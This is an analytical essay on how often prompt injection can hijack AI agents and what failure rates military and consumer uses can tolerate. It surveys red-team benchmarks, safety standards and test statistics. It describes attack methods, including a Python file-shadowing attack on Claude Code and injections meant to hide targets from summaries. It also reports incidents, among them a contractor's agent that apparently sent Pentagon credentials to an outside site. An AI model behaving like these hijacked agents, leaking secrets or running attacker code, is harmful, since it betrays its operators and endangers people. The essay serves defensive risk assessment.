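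Argon, the best attacker, also scored 87 percent on a test of exploiting software flaws, while the other attacking models that Google compared scored between 22 and 54 percent. If models that are better at hacking are also better at prompt injection, p for a fixed defence will rise as attackers get access to better models. Attackers have the most freedom with models they can download and run privately, but for now those models are weaker. Three of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, broke at most about 3 percent of the scenarios that Argon defended.

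Some defences leave an attacker little to learn. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a method that revises injections using feedback on why they failed. On one benchmark, it raised success rates from below 4 percent to between 33 and 90 percent, depending on the model. On another, they added a filter that isolates the agent's tool calls from untrusted text. With the filter, fixed attacks and both adaptive methods they tried each succeeded 0.4 percent of the time. Revising the injections didn't help, presumably because their wording no longer determined whether they succeeded.

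### Practising in private

An attacker can learn which injections work by trying them on an imitation of the target, built with the same model or a similar one, and then use only those against the real target. The failed attempts happen on the attacker's own system, so the defender can't count them, block their source or learn from them, and the first injection the defender sees may already be effective.

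Shade works much like this, because it does all its learning before its first attempt on Opus 5. Its success rate is high from the start, so a defender watching for gradual improvement would see none.

Practice makes an attacker more likely to succeed before being caught. If the defender has a 10 percent chance of catching each failure and ending the campaign, an attacker with a 1 percent success rate per attempt succeeds before being caught 9 percent of the time. An attacker who has practised until the rate is 20 percent does so 71 percent of the time. The campaign then lasts fewer than four attempts on average, so the defender's analysts get hardly any warnings to investigate.

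Practice also reduces the amount of material an attacker needs. At a 20 percent success rate, an attacker needs four attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 69 at 1 percent. In the earlier example, where one in 200 planted documents reached a suitable agent, the attacker would have to plant 800 documents instead of 13,800. Either number is easy to reach by copying files, but with printed pages the difference could determine whether the attack is practical.

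Practicing on an imitation helps an attacker more when the imitation closely matches the target. Jain and colleagues saved the attacks from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The attacks succeeded again in 67 percent of trials on the same model but in only 12 percent on a different one. Transfer also depended on direction. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, while those developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

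Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) similarly found, in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, that injections optimised on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, did not transfer to GPT-5. Practising on a small free model is therefore a poor way to prepare for an attack on a leading commercial one.

An enemy who knows which commercial model a headquarters uses can practise on that model instead. But the provider keeps records and may notice an account that submits thousands of injections. Practising on a downloaded model avoids this risk, though the resulting injections are less likely to work on the headquarters' model.

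### How much of this a real attacker could repeat

These tests give attackers several advantages. The newer Shade, like the older one, practised on the scenarios it was scored on, and Anthropic says the newer one's results reflect a "highly permissive threat model". In the browser tests, the attacker could retry the same page and task 64 times, whereas an enemy planting documents doesn't know what an officer will ask the agent to do with them.

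That objection is weaker against an attacker who practises on a range of tasks. Hofer and colleagues also optimised injections over many tasks at once. These injections worked on tasks not used in the optimisation, as long as the model stayed the same, so knowing the exact task seems to matter less than knowing the model.

The feedback attackers received is a more serious limitation. In the browser tests, a language model read a full account of what the agent had done after each failed attempt. Even the email contest, which hid the assistant's answers, told teams which steps of the attack had worked and imposed no penalty for failing. Someone who leaves a flash drive in an abandoned building gets none of this. The attacker without a history in *Adaptive Adversaries* is probably a better model for that person, and it never won. More information also helped attackers in other tests. Gemini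 3.8 Flash broke 8 of 100 scenarios when it could read Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning, and none when it couldn't.

An attacker who plants documents will therefore learn little during the campaign, so p should stay close to the level the attacker reached while practicing beforehand. Websites and emails may give the attacker some feedback, for instance when an agent follows a link or replies.

Defenders also improve between attempts. After the main phase of the email contest, the organisers strengthened the defences, blocked rewordings of earlier attacks and invited people to try again. In five weeks and 90,916 submissions, nobody beat the full set of defences around GPT-4o-mini. The organisers changed many things at once, so it isn't clear which change helped most. The second phase was also shorter and drew fewer new participants. Still, this result is the best evidence here that a defender who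 responds to attacks can get ahead of attackers who are also adapting.

Smaller changes can help against some attacks but not others. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defending model to trust its main task over later additions that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, the share of contests in which attacks succeeded fell from 41 to 26 percent. In the two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a scenario about leaking a password, they stayed at 18 of 45.

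With captured documents, the defender may even be able to keep improving after the enemy no longer can. The enemy has to settle on the wording of an injection before abandoning the building, and the defender can process the papers months later with a newer model and new detectors. But the defender can't wait if the papers contain something urgent, such as the location of a depot that is still in use. And if the injection is on a website the enemy still controls, the enemy can replace it every night.

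## Failure rates tolerated in consumer products, weapons and classified networks

Anyone who deploys an AI agent today accepts some chance that an attacker will hijack it. Whether an attack success rate of 0.1 percent per attempt is low enough depends on how many injected instructions the agent will read, how much harm a hijack can do and who bears the loss. A company selling a shopping assistant might accept that rate, but it could be far too high for an agent that helps choose military targets.

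### Consumer agents

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell browser agents, although OpenAI doubts that prompt injection will ever go away and Anthropic called a 1 percent success rate a meaningful risk. Newer products do better in testing. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios when an injection probe and a filter on the agent's actions were active. Without these safeguards, the success rate was 3.7 percent, so a business that builds its own agent without them could still see attacks succeed.

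A company can put a price on the remaining risk. Suppose its shopping agent has a million users, each user's agent reads ten injected instructions a year, attacks succeed 0.1 percent of the time, and a successful attack costs the user $200 on average:

- Successful attacks per year: 1,000,000 × 10 × 0.001 = 10,000
- Total loss: 10,000 × $200 = $2 million, or $2 per user

The company could refund every victim by charging each user an extra $2 a year. If the attacks are independent, it can budget for the refunds accurately, because in 19 years out of 20 the number of successes will be within about 200 of 10,000. A better model that cut p to 0.01 percent would save $1.8 million a year, so switching would benefit the company only if the better model cost less than that.

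Banks and shops lose a small fraction of 1 percent of card spending to fraud. They accept this loss because stopping all fraud would mean turning away many honest customers. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50. It is less clear how that limit applies when an attacker hijacks an agent that the cardholder told to shop.

The average loss would also be $200 if 1 percent of victims lost $20,000 and the rest lost nothing. Money can't undo some consumer harms, such as the leak of a medical record. And if one new injection works on every copy of the agent, most of the year's 10,000 successes could come in a single week, before the company has a fix. Still, most of these losses are small compared with the company's income, and it can spread them over a million customers.

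A military headquarters can't spread out the losses from a hijacked agent. If its agent reads 1,000 injected instructions, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, the expected number of hijacks is one, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. If a hijack sends a convoy's route to the enemy, the people in the convoy bear the whole loss. An enemy might also spend a great deal to protect a single ammunition depot, whereas a thief has little reason to spend $1,000 to steal $200.

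### Two meanings of one in a billion

The strictest published failure rates in the US military apply to nuclear weapons. The criteria date from 1968, and the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of its handbook on nuclear weapons, lists them:

- In normal conditions, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime.
- In an accident or other abnormal conditions, such as a plane crash or a lightning strike, it must be no more than one in a million per event.
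- If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million.

The first two limits apply only before the weapon receives the signals that enable it, so they don't cover someone who obtains those signals and sends them. People who quote the limits often leave out this condition.

Much of the protection comes from two switches called stronglinks, which keep electricity away from the firing system. Each lets electricity through only after receiving its own pattern of long and short pulses, and locks if the pattern is wrong. The weapon doesn't store the first pattern, so a person has to enter it. The second pattern usually comes from sensors that recognise the weapon's expected flight path. Engineers design each switch so that a natural source, such as lightning, has far less than a one in a million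 chance of activating it.

Lightning can match the pattern only by chance, however many times it strikes. A person who knew the pattern could open the switch on the first attempt, so the one in a million figure doesn't apply to that person. *DoDM 3150.02* (2014), the Department of Defense's manual on nuclear weapon safety, has separate rules for deliberate misuse. It requires measures to prevent deliberate unauthorized arming or launch, but sets no probability for them. The measures include guards, background checks and a rule that nobody works on a weapon alone. The department tests the guards with mock attacks.

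Civil aviation also uses one in a billion, but per flight hour. American and European regulators apply it to each failure that could destroy a large airliner, such as the loss of all flight controls. The number came from accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight hours, and the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore allowed one catastrophic system failure per ten million hours and divided that allowance equally among the roughly 100 ways they assumed an aircraft could fail catastrophically.

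For each type of failure, a limit of one in a billion per hour comes to about one in 13,000 over the life of an airliner that flies 75,000 hours. The nuclear limit for normal conditions is also quoted as "one in a billion", but it covers a weapon's whole lifetime, so it is 75,000 times stricter.

Aircraft designers reach such low rates by ensuring that a catastrophe requires several independent failures. Suppose a pilot needs at least one of two control systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion. But a saboteur who can disable one system can often disable the other, so the two probabilities can't simply be multiplied. After the hijackings of September 2001, US regulators required stronger cockpit doors without setting an acceptable number of hijackings per flight hour.

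A prompt injection is closer to the hijacking than to the broken cable because someone causes it deliberately. An agent's failure rate on ordinary documents can't be used as its failure rate against an attacker who writes documents to make it fail. The attacker will also look for an injection that beats both the model and its detector, so multiplying their failure rates could badly understate the risk.

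### Safety rules for other weapons

Most other US military equipment comes under a more general safety standard, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). The current version is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). In 2024 a Pentagon working group was considering whether to revise the standard or replace some or all of it with a civilian one, according to a presentation by DeLuca.

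Under the standard, engineers rate each hazard by how bad an accident could be and how likely it is. A hazard that could kill someone or cost $10 million or more is "catastrophic". Likelihood ranges from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million, with a final level for hazards that have been "eliminated". An appendix gives numbers for the other levels, but only as examples. The two ratings together give a risk level, and even an improbable catastrophe counts as a medium risk.

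These levels don't forbid anything by themselves, because the standard defines an "acceptable" risk as one that an official with the right authority is willing to accept without further measures. However, a program can call a hazard eliminated only if the design makes the accident impossible, so training and warnings aren't enough. By the same reasoning, a prompt telling an agent to ignore instructions in captured documents might reduce the hazard but couldn't eliminate it.

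The standard defines an accident, or "mishap", as an event that causes unintentional harm. The hijacking of an agent arguably qualifies, since the agent's operators didn't intend the harm, though the attacker did. Whether or not it qualifies, the standard's method of estimating likelihood from past accidents and failure rates wasn't designed to account for someone trying to cause the accident.

It is more useful on software, which engineers place in one of five categories according to how much control it has, from "autonomous" down to "no safety impact". They also use fault trees, diagrams that trace how smaller failures could combine into an accident. Smith's presentation on software in fault trees quotes a Pentagon handbook that sets the probability of software failure at 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. The engineer therefore assumes that the software will fail and checks whether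 the rest of the system still prevents the accident.

That assumption suits prompt injection well, and it matches the advice from Schneier and his colleagues to assume that the initial injection will succeed, but the categories are a poorer fit. An agent that summarises captured documents would probably belong in the fourth category, "influential", just above software with no effect on safety, because it gives people information and controls no equipment. Yet an enemy could keep a depot off a target list just by influencing the people who draw up the list.

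The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires testing to give enough confidence that an autonomous weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Weapons that use AI also have to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. The directive requires designers to "minimize the probability and consequences of failures", but doesn't give a maximum probability. It leaves minimum thresholds for risk and reliability to the department's research and engineering office.

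The directive doesn't cover many of the agents that an enemy could attack with text. It excludes systems that aren't weapons, such as an agent that reads captured papers. It also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it probably wouldn't cover ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army platform for agents that would work inside an enemy's computers.

The directive may change. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update. He asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgment.

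### Rules for classified networks

Classified networks have no official limit on leak rates comparable to the nuclear limits. Their security rules mostly specify how to build the system. For example, an agency moves data between a secret network and an unclassified one through a gateway called a cross-domain solution. Typical requirements for the gateway include hardware that lets data travel in only one direction and several independent filters that nothing can bypass.

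These rules draw partly on a mathematical model of secrecy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote for the US Air Force in the 1970s. Under it, a program cleared for secret data may read unclassified files but may not write to them, because it could copy secrets into them. A system either enforces this rule or it doesn't, so nobody has to decide how many violations a year are acceptable.

The rule blocks injections meant to make an agent send a file outside, but it still allows hostile text in. For example, a captured letter can move from an unclassified scanner to a secret network, where an agent reads it. The gateway filters for things like malware, damaged files and forbidden words, and a polite request to leave out one supply depot contains none of these.

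Kenneth Biba's model, also from the 1970s, protects data from tampering by reversing the reading rule, so that a trusted program may not read untrusted data. That would stop the injection, but an intelligence agent that followed the rule strictly couldn't read captured documents.

### From a tolerated risk to a required success rate

The limit on p is the tolerated risk divided by the expected number of attempts, as in the earlier example of the headquarters. If an agent reads 10,000 injected instructions a year and its owner will tolerate a one in a million chance of a hijack in that year, p can be at most about one in ten billion. A measured rate of 0.1 percent is ten million times that limit.

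A one-in-a-million limit is extremely strict for most jobs. The next table uses the example probabilities from MIL-STD-882E, counted per year, assuming that every hijack could kill someone. The last two columns give the highest p that would keep an agent at each level.

| Level | Chance per year | Risk level | Highest p with 100 attempts | Highest p with 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | No limit | No limit |
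| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | 1 in 950 | 1 in 95,000 |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Remote | 1 in 1 million to 0.1% | Serious | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Improbable | Less than 1 in 1 million | Medium | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, about 1 in 1,400 prompt injection attempts against Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded. At that rate, a hijack would rate as "probable" with 100 independent attempts a year and would be almost certain with 10,000. Lowering the risk from high to serious would require cutting the success rate about 70-fold for 100 attempts a year and more than 7,000-fold for 10,000.

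The number of attempts should include those against every system that the tolerated risk covers. If an army has 1,000 headquarters and wants at most a 1 percent chance that any of them is compromised, it has to count the hostile documents that all 1,000 will read. It can't allow each headquarters its own 1 percent chance.

Most hijacks won't kill anyone, so the requirement can be looser. Suppose other checks catch all but one in 1,000 hijacks before they do serious harm. With 10,000 attempts a year and a tolerance of one in a million for serious harm, p can then be 1 in 10 million, which is still 10,000 times lower than 0.1 percent. If p stayed at 0.1 percent, there would be about ten hijacks a year, and the other checks would have to stop all but one in ten million of them. Limiting what the agent can do is the most plausible way to get anywhere near that.

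The requirement is harder to think about as a rate because an agent may be easier to fool on some tasks than on others. An attacker with 10,000 attempts at one task will almost certainly succeed if the agent can be fooled even 0.1 percent of the time on that task. The risk on a randomly chosen task is then roughly the share of tasks with such a weakness, so a one in a million tolerance would allow about one weak task in a million. In Anthropic's screen-based test of Opus 5, one scenario in 14 was weak. Showing that a model met the one in a million tolerance would be a separate problem from meeting it.

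### Are people any better?

No human analyst could meet a limit of one in ten billion. In 1943 British intelligence dressed a corpse as a Royal Marines officer, planted false letters on it about an invasion of Greece and left it in the sea off Spain. German intelligence believed the letters, and Germany strengthened its forces in Greece before the Allies landed in Sicily. When companies test their staff with fake phishing emails, several people in a hundred often click the link. If prompt injections succeeded against an agent at that rate per attempt, its developer would probably delay the launch.

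People also do badly at some of the work that agents would take over. The official notice about the Pentagon's automated classification system, cited by DefenseScoop, describes high error rates and frequent over-classification under the current manual process. At one minute per page, checking the department's backlog of 140 million pages would take about 1,170 people a full year.

Delay also does harm. Josh Wallin, a researcher at a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that over-classified information may not reach allies who need it. He thought most information wasn't sensitive enough for a classification mistake to matter much, but warned that an automated system could make such mistakes faster. Someone could then piece together a secret from several individually harmless documents.

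Armies already accept serious risks, including training accidents and attacks in which commanders expect to lose soldiers, so it would be odd for them to reject a document agent because it might miss one depot. Suppose captured files mention 1,000 depots, and analysts have time to read 5 percent of the files. They would find about 50 depots. An agent that read everything but left out 20 depots because of injections would report 980.

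That comparison slightly overstates the agent's advantage, because the enemy chose which 20 depots to hide and probably chose the most valuable. The analysts also know which files they haven't read, but an officer with a summary that looks complete has no reason to keep searching. Still, those 20 would have to be very valuable for 50 depots to be the better result.

Human errors differ from an agent's in ways that matter for a persistent attacker. A trick that fools one analyst may fail on the next, who has different experience and may be in a suspicious mood. Copies of one model are more likely to fail together, and can do so thousands of times in a morning. A person summarising a captured letter would also be surprised to find a paragraph addressed to the summariser. A fair comparison would give people and agents the same hostile documents and the same task, and count how often each goes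 wrong over the whole campaign, instead of relying on a single error rate for each.

Comparing agents with humans is a good argument for using agents to search, translate and draft, because an analyst can go back to the original page, compare two summaries or read a random sample. For these tasks, the expected number of errors, np, is a reasonable measure, and an agent that produces ten hijacked summaries a year may still be much better than leaving the documents unread.

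It is a weak argument for letting an agent take actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a file outside the network, deleting the only copy of a record or firing a weapon. The cumulative probability matters more for these actions. A person who has to approve each one can also make mistakes, but the attacker then has to get past both the model and the person.

Some military use already follows this division. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that on classified systems Claude worked more like a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. It had no connection to anything that could carry out a weapon command. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The 2023 directive is less definite, requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force",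 which does not rule out weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each one.

Some drafts also need strict limits on failure rates, because people use them to make irreversible decisions. An officer who approves every strike can stop one that the agent proposes by mistake, but can't approve or reject a strike on a depot that the summary left out. If commanders decide that a road or a building is safe because the summary doesn't mention it, the summary needs a stricter limit than an ordinary search result.

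### A contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

A single login can easily let an AI agent act as well as draft, as a case from October 2026 shows. *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a WIRED investigation. According to WIRED's sources, a contractor for the consulting firm Accenture connected a personal Claude Code account to a sensitive Pentagon system and let the agent run there for two months. The contractor wanted it to write code and set up cloud servers, and gave it login details with administrative access.

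The agent then appears to have sent the login details, passwords and a map of the network to an outside website. Accenture says an independent investigation found the allegations "to be without merit", but hasn't said who carried it out. The Defense Department declined to comment on the state of its networks.

No prompt injection was reported in this case, but NIST had flagged the website as high risk. 凤凰网's *美媒曝五角大楼安全事故* (2026), a longer Chinese summary of WIRED's report, explains that a flaw in the site could let attackers inject instructions into AI coding agents and steal credentials. The agent was therefore exposed to a possible injection, but the leak may have happened simply because it was using the site to do its job.

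The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's internet-connected network for unclassified information, and there is no evidence that hackers got into a classified network. Several intelligence agencies use the system, which holds sensitive data that officials have to review before release. The Pentagon doesn't currently allow its staff to use Claude, but this agent still got onto the network. WIRED's sources also say that Accenture didn't initially report the incident to the government, although contractors have to report incidents within 72 hours.

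An attacker may gain more from NIPRNet than its unclassified status suggests. Programmers test some tools there before installing them on isolated secret and top secret networks, so someone with stolen credentials could hide a back door in the code and wait for the Pentagon to install it on those networks. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the National Security Agency, told WIRED that automated checks look for programming flaws and may not recognise a deliberate back door.

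## What a test without a successful attack can prove

Several tests of recent AI agents ended without a successful prompt injection, and the developers reported an attack success rate of 0 percent. That figure covers only the attempts the testers made, and the true success rate per attempt, p, may still be above zero, because a short test can easily miss a rare event. If p is 0.1 percent, a test of 100 attempts will produce no successful attacks about 90 percent of the time.

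### The rule of three

A long run of failures rules out high values of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent, the chance that all n fail is (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 percent, 300 attempts would all fail only 4.9 percent of the time, so a tester who sees 300 straight failures has good reason to think p is below 1 percent.

By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce such a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest value they can't reject solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So:

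**95 percent upper bound on p ≈ 3/n**

This is the rule of three. The last column of the table sets p to its upper bound and shows how many attempts a defender could face before the total risk passed 1 percent.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on p | Attempts a defender could face at 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 33 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 1,000 |
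| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 10,000 |

To support a total risk limit of 1 percent, a test must include about 300 times as many attempts as the campaign it represents. The headquarters that expects 1,000 injected instructions would need to see 300,000 attacks fail in a row. The per-attempt limit of one in ten billion, mentioned earlier for the strictest military tolerances, would require 30 billion consecutive failures.

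The upper bound is pessimistic, and p is probably lower. For a less pessimistic estimate, suppose the tester starts with no idea of p and treats every value from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After n failures, the chance that the next m attempts also fail is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 1,000 failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts is therefore about 50 percent. A tester who had good reason to expect a low p from the start would calculate a lower chance of a success, but the extra confidence would come from that reason and not from the test.

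### Zero successes in a browser

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 as a browser agent in 110 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. The agent ran in auto mode, which combines injection probes with a filter that checks each action before the agent takes it. None of the 1,100 attempts succeeded.

If all 1,100 attempts are independent, the upper bound on p is 0.27 percent. If the ten attempts at each scenario always succeed or fail together, the test has only 110 independent attempts, and the bound is 2.7 percent.

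The results without safeguards suggest that 0.27 percent is too optimistic. Without them, 29 attempts succeeded, all in the same ten scenarios. If every attempt had had the same chance, the successes would have been spread across about 26 scenarios. A tester therefore learns much less from repeating an attack in one scenario than from trying it in a new one, and a cautious buyer should use 2.7 percent.

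Even that bound does not rule out weaknesses that work only occasionally. Suppose 6 percent of scenarios had a weakness that an attacker could exploit once in 20 attempts on average. The test would have had about a 7 percent chance of finding nothing. An attacker who found one of those scenarios and made 100 attempts there would almost certainly succeed.

The test also can't establish that Fable 5.1 is safer than its predecessor when auto mode is on. One attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, after the session had fallen back to an older model. If attacks on Fable 5.1 had the same success rate, one in 1,100, the whole test would still record no successful attacks 37 percent of the time. The Decoder reported no successful attacks against Claude Opus 5, but by the rule of three, up to 2.3 percent of scenarios could still be vulnerable.

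### Six thousand emails

The browser test covered many scenarios with few attempts at each, whereas a public challenge that Willison (2026) reported in June drew many attempts at a single scenario. Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 an email address and invited strangers to make it leak a secret file. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and nobody got the secret.

Treating every email as independent gives an upper bound of 0.05 percent. Counting each person only once, on the assumption that one person's emails tend to fail for the same reason, raises the bound to 0.15 percent.

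Both figures are probably too low. Irarrázaval (2026), in *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, described the first 4,000 emails. After a few hundred attacks, the agent began skipping messages that looked like earlier ones, and he had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. Later senders were therefore attacking an agent that already expected an attack. An attacker who sends one good email to a busy office would not face that added suspicion. If only the first 500 emails were a fair test, the bound is 0.6 percent.

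Most of the senders also tried once and left. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than someone who sends 20 variations at once. The agent's instructions specifically forbade revealing the secret file, which was the one thing everyone wanted, but contained no rule against leaving a message out of a summary.

The same model did far worse in the computer-use tests mentioned earlier, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. The email result impressed Willison, but he still wouldn't deploy a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might get through.

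### The Claude Code case

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, runs commands on the user's own computer. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the agent's default for most individual and team subscribers. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which attacked the agent ten times in each of 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode, and the same was true for Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In Codex, OpenAI's competing product, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with an automatic reviewer switched on.

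The rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound on the attack success rate for each Claude model of 0.42 percent if all 720 attempts are treated as independent, or about 4 percent if only the scenarios are.

The result is weaker evidence for auto mode itself. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and they hardly worked on the newer ones even without safeguards. They succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts across the three models. Auto mode therefore had only about two attacks to stop, and a filter that catches half of all attacks would have had a one in four chance of stopping both.

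In a harder test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's filter missed 12 percent of them, and 7 percent after Anthropic improved it. The attacks were designed to find the filter's weak points, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The earlier result of zero doesn't apply to ordinary use either.

The day after Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) wrote that he wanted more independent confirmation. He described one attack he thought no version of auto mode could stop, in which ordinary-looking instructions for running a project's tests lead the agent to install a malicious package.

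Less than three weeks later, on August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode on his blog, Embrace The Red. As The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes it, the user only asks for a summary of a web page. The site leads Claude to download an archive of encoded records, along with a program for decoding them. Claude refuses to run the unfamiliar program, as Rehberger had planned, and writes its own decoder. But the archive also contains a file with the same name as a standard part of Python. When Claude runs its decoder in the same folder as that file, Python loads the file and runs the attacker's code on the user's machine. In one version, that code started a second Claude session with its own tools.

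Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version worked in three of five runs, and two configurations of another version worked in three of five and four of five. The total is ten of 15, or 67 percent. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38 to 88 percent, assuming all three were equally effective. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Even 38 percent is about 90 times the 0.42 percent bound.

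In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious process and tried to stop it, and auto mode blocked the command.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report without treating the attack as a vulnerability to fix. He paraphrases the company as saying that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort filter, not a security guarantee. Anthropic had also conceded in its August announcement that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk. Rehberger finds this position hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0.00 percent figure. Crosley thinks Anthropic's answer was honest but that nobody should have marketed the number as a property of the product. That seems right, because the number depended at least as much on Trajectory Labs' choice of attacks as on the product.

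Anthropic could make a narrower defence, that the attack is not a prompt injection. Willison (2026) first discussed it as one, then accepted a reader's point that the model never follows an instruction from the attacker. He now calls it a "confused environment attack", in which the files around the agent make a reasonable action harmful. Under that definition, the 0.00 percent for prompt injection still stands, even though the owner has lost control of the computer.

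### Why the bound didn't cover the new attack

The rule of three assumes that future attempts come from the same population as the tested ones. For example, an inspector who finds no defects in 720 bolts from one factory has learned only about that factory's bolts.

Suppose a share w of an attacker's attempts are of a new kind that succeeds at rate q, and the rest are of the tested kind, which succeeds at rate r. The overall rate is:

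**p = wq + (1 − w)r**

A test that includes no attacks of a new kind can put an upper limit only on the success rate of the kinds it included. The attacker decides how often to use the new kind. An attacker who has found something like Rehberger's method will use nothing else, so their success rate per attempt will be that of the new method, which nobody has measured.

A random sample can miss dangerous attacks even when the tested population includes them. If one attack in 1,000 is of a kind that always works, a random sample of 720 has a 49 percent chance of containing none. The average p over that population would be 0.1 percent, well within the bound, but an attacker who knows which kind works can use only that kind.

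The bound is therefore most useful for attackers who resemble the testers. The email result would reasonably apply to curious strangers who each send an agent one or two messages. But a headquarters has to plan for an intelligence service that can rent the same model and spend six months working on it, and the testers don't represent that kind of attacker.

### The older argument about software

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method can show that software fails rarely enough for lives to depend on it. For an aircraft system limited to one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of testing without a failure. That would take one computer about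 342,000 years, or a thousand computers in parallel about 342 years.

Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* also rejects two ways around the problem. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs, but these also need too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write the same program, so that one version can work where another fails. This produces very low failure rates only if the versions fail independently. The paper explains that experiments can't justify that assumption at very low failure rates, and that other arguments for it aren't strong enough to take it for granted.

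Other specialists agree about the limits of testing. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a 1993 paper by Littlewood and Strigini on these limits. It also notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

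In one respect, the argument is weaker for language models, because attempts are quick and cheap. Irarrázaval spent about $500 on model use for the 6,000 emails, or about 8 cents each. At that price, the 300,000 attempts for the headquarters would cost $25,000, which an army can afford. Three million attempts, enough for a bound of one in a million, would cost $250,000. Only the most extreme requirements are too expensive to test, such as one that needs 30 billion attempts and would cost $2.5 billion.

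But testers can't buy 300,000 attacks that represent what a real attacker will write. Engineers can record the conditions an aircraft meets in service and test its software on them, because the weather doesn't change in response to the software. A prompt injection attacker, however, looks for inputs that the testers left out. The old argument is therefore stronger here, because more testing narrows the bound without making it apply to the attacks that an attacker will use.

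Products also change faster than anyone can test them at this scale. Claude Code had three new releases within 48 hours of Crosley's article. One of them stopped auto mode from automatically approving several kinds of action, though Anthropic didn't claim in the release notes that this would prevent Rehberger's attack. Strictly speaking, a run of failed attacks on one version is evidence only about that version.

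Nearly the same problem with independence applies here. Anthropic points out that auto mode's probes and action filter work at different points, so an attack "would have to defeat both independently". But every step of Rehberger's attack looked harmless, which gave it a good chance of passing both. It contained no injected instruction for the probes to find and no obviously dangerous command for the filter to block.

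### Forecasting rare failures

An ordinary test records only whether each attempt succeeded, so it misses differences between attacks that failed. Two failed attacks may have very different success rates, such as one in 100 and one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that difference to estimate the rates of model failures too rare to appear in the test.

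Some researchers measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. They can repeat the prompt many times or, for a specific answer, calculate the chance from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to estimate that of the worst prompt in a much larger collection. The method comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate floods bigger than any on record.

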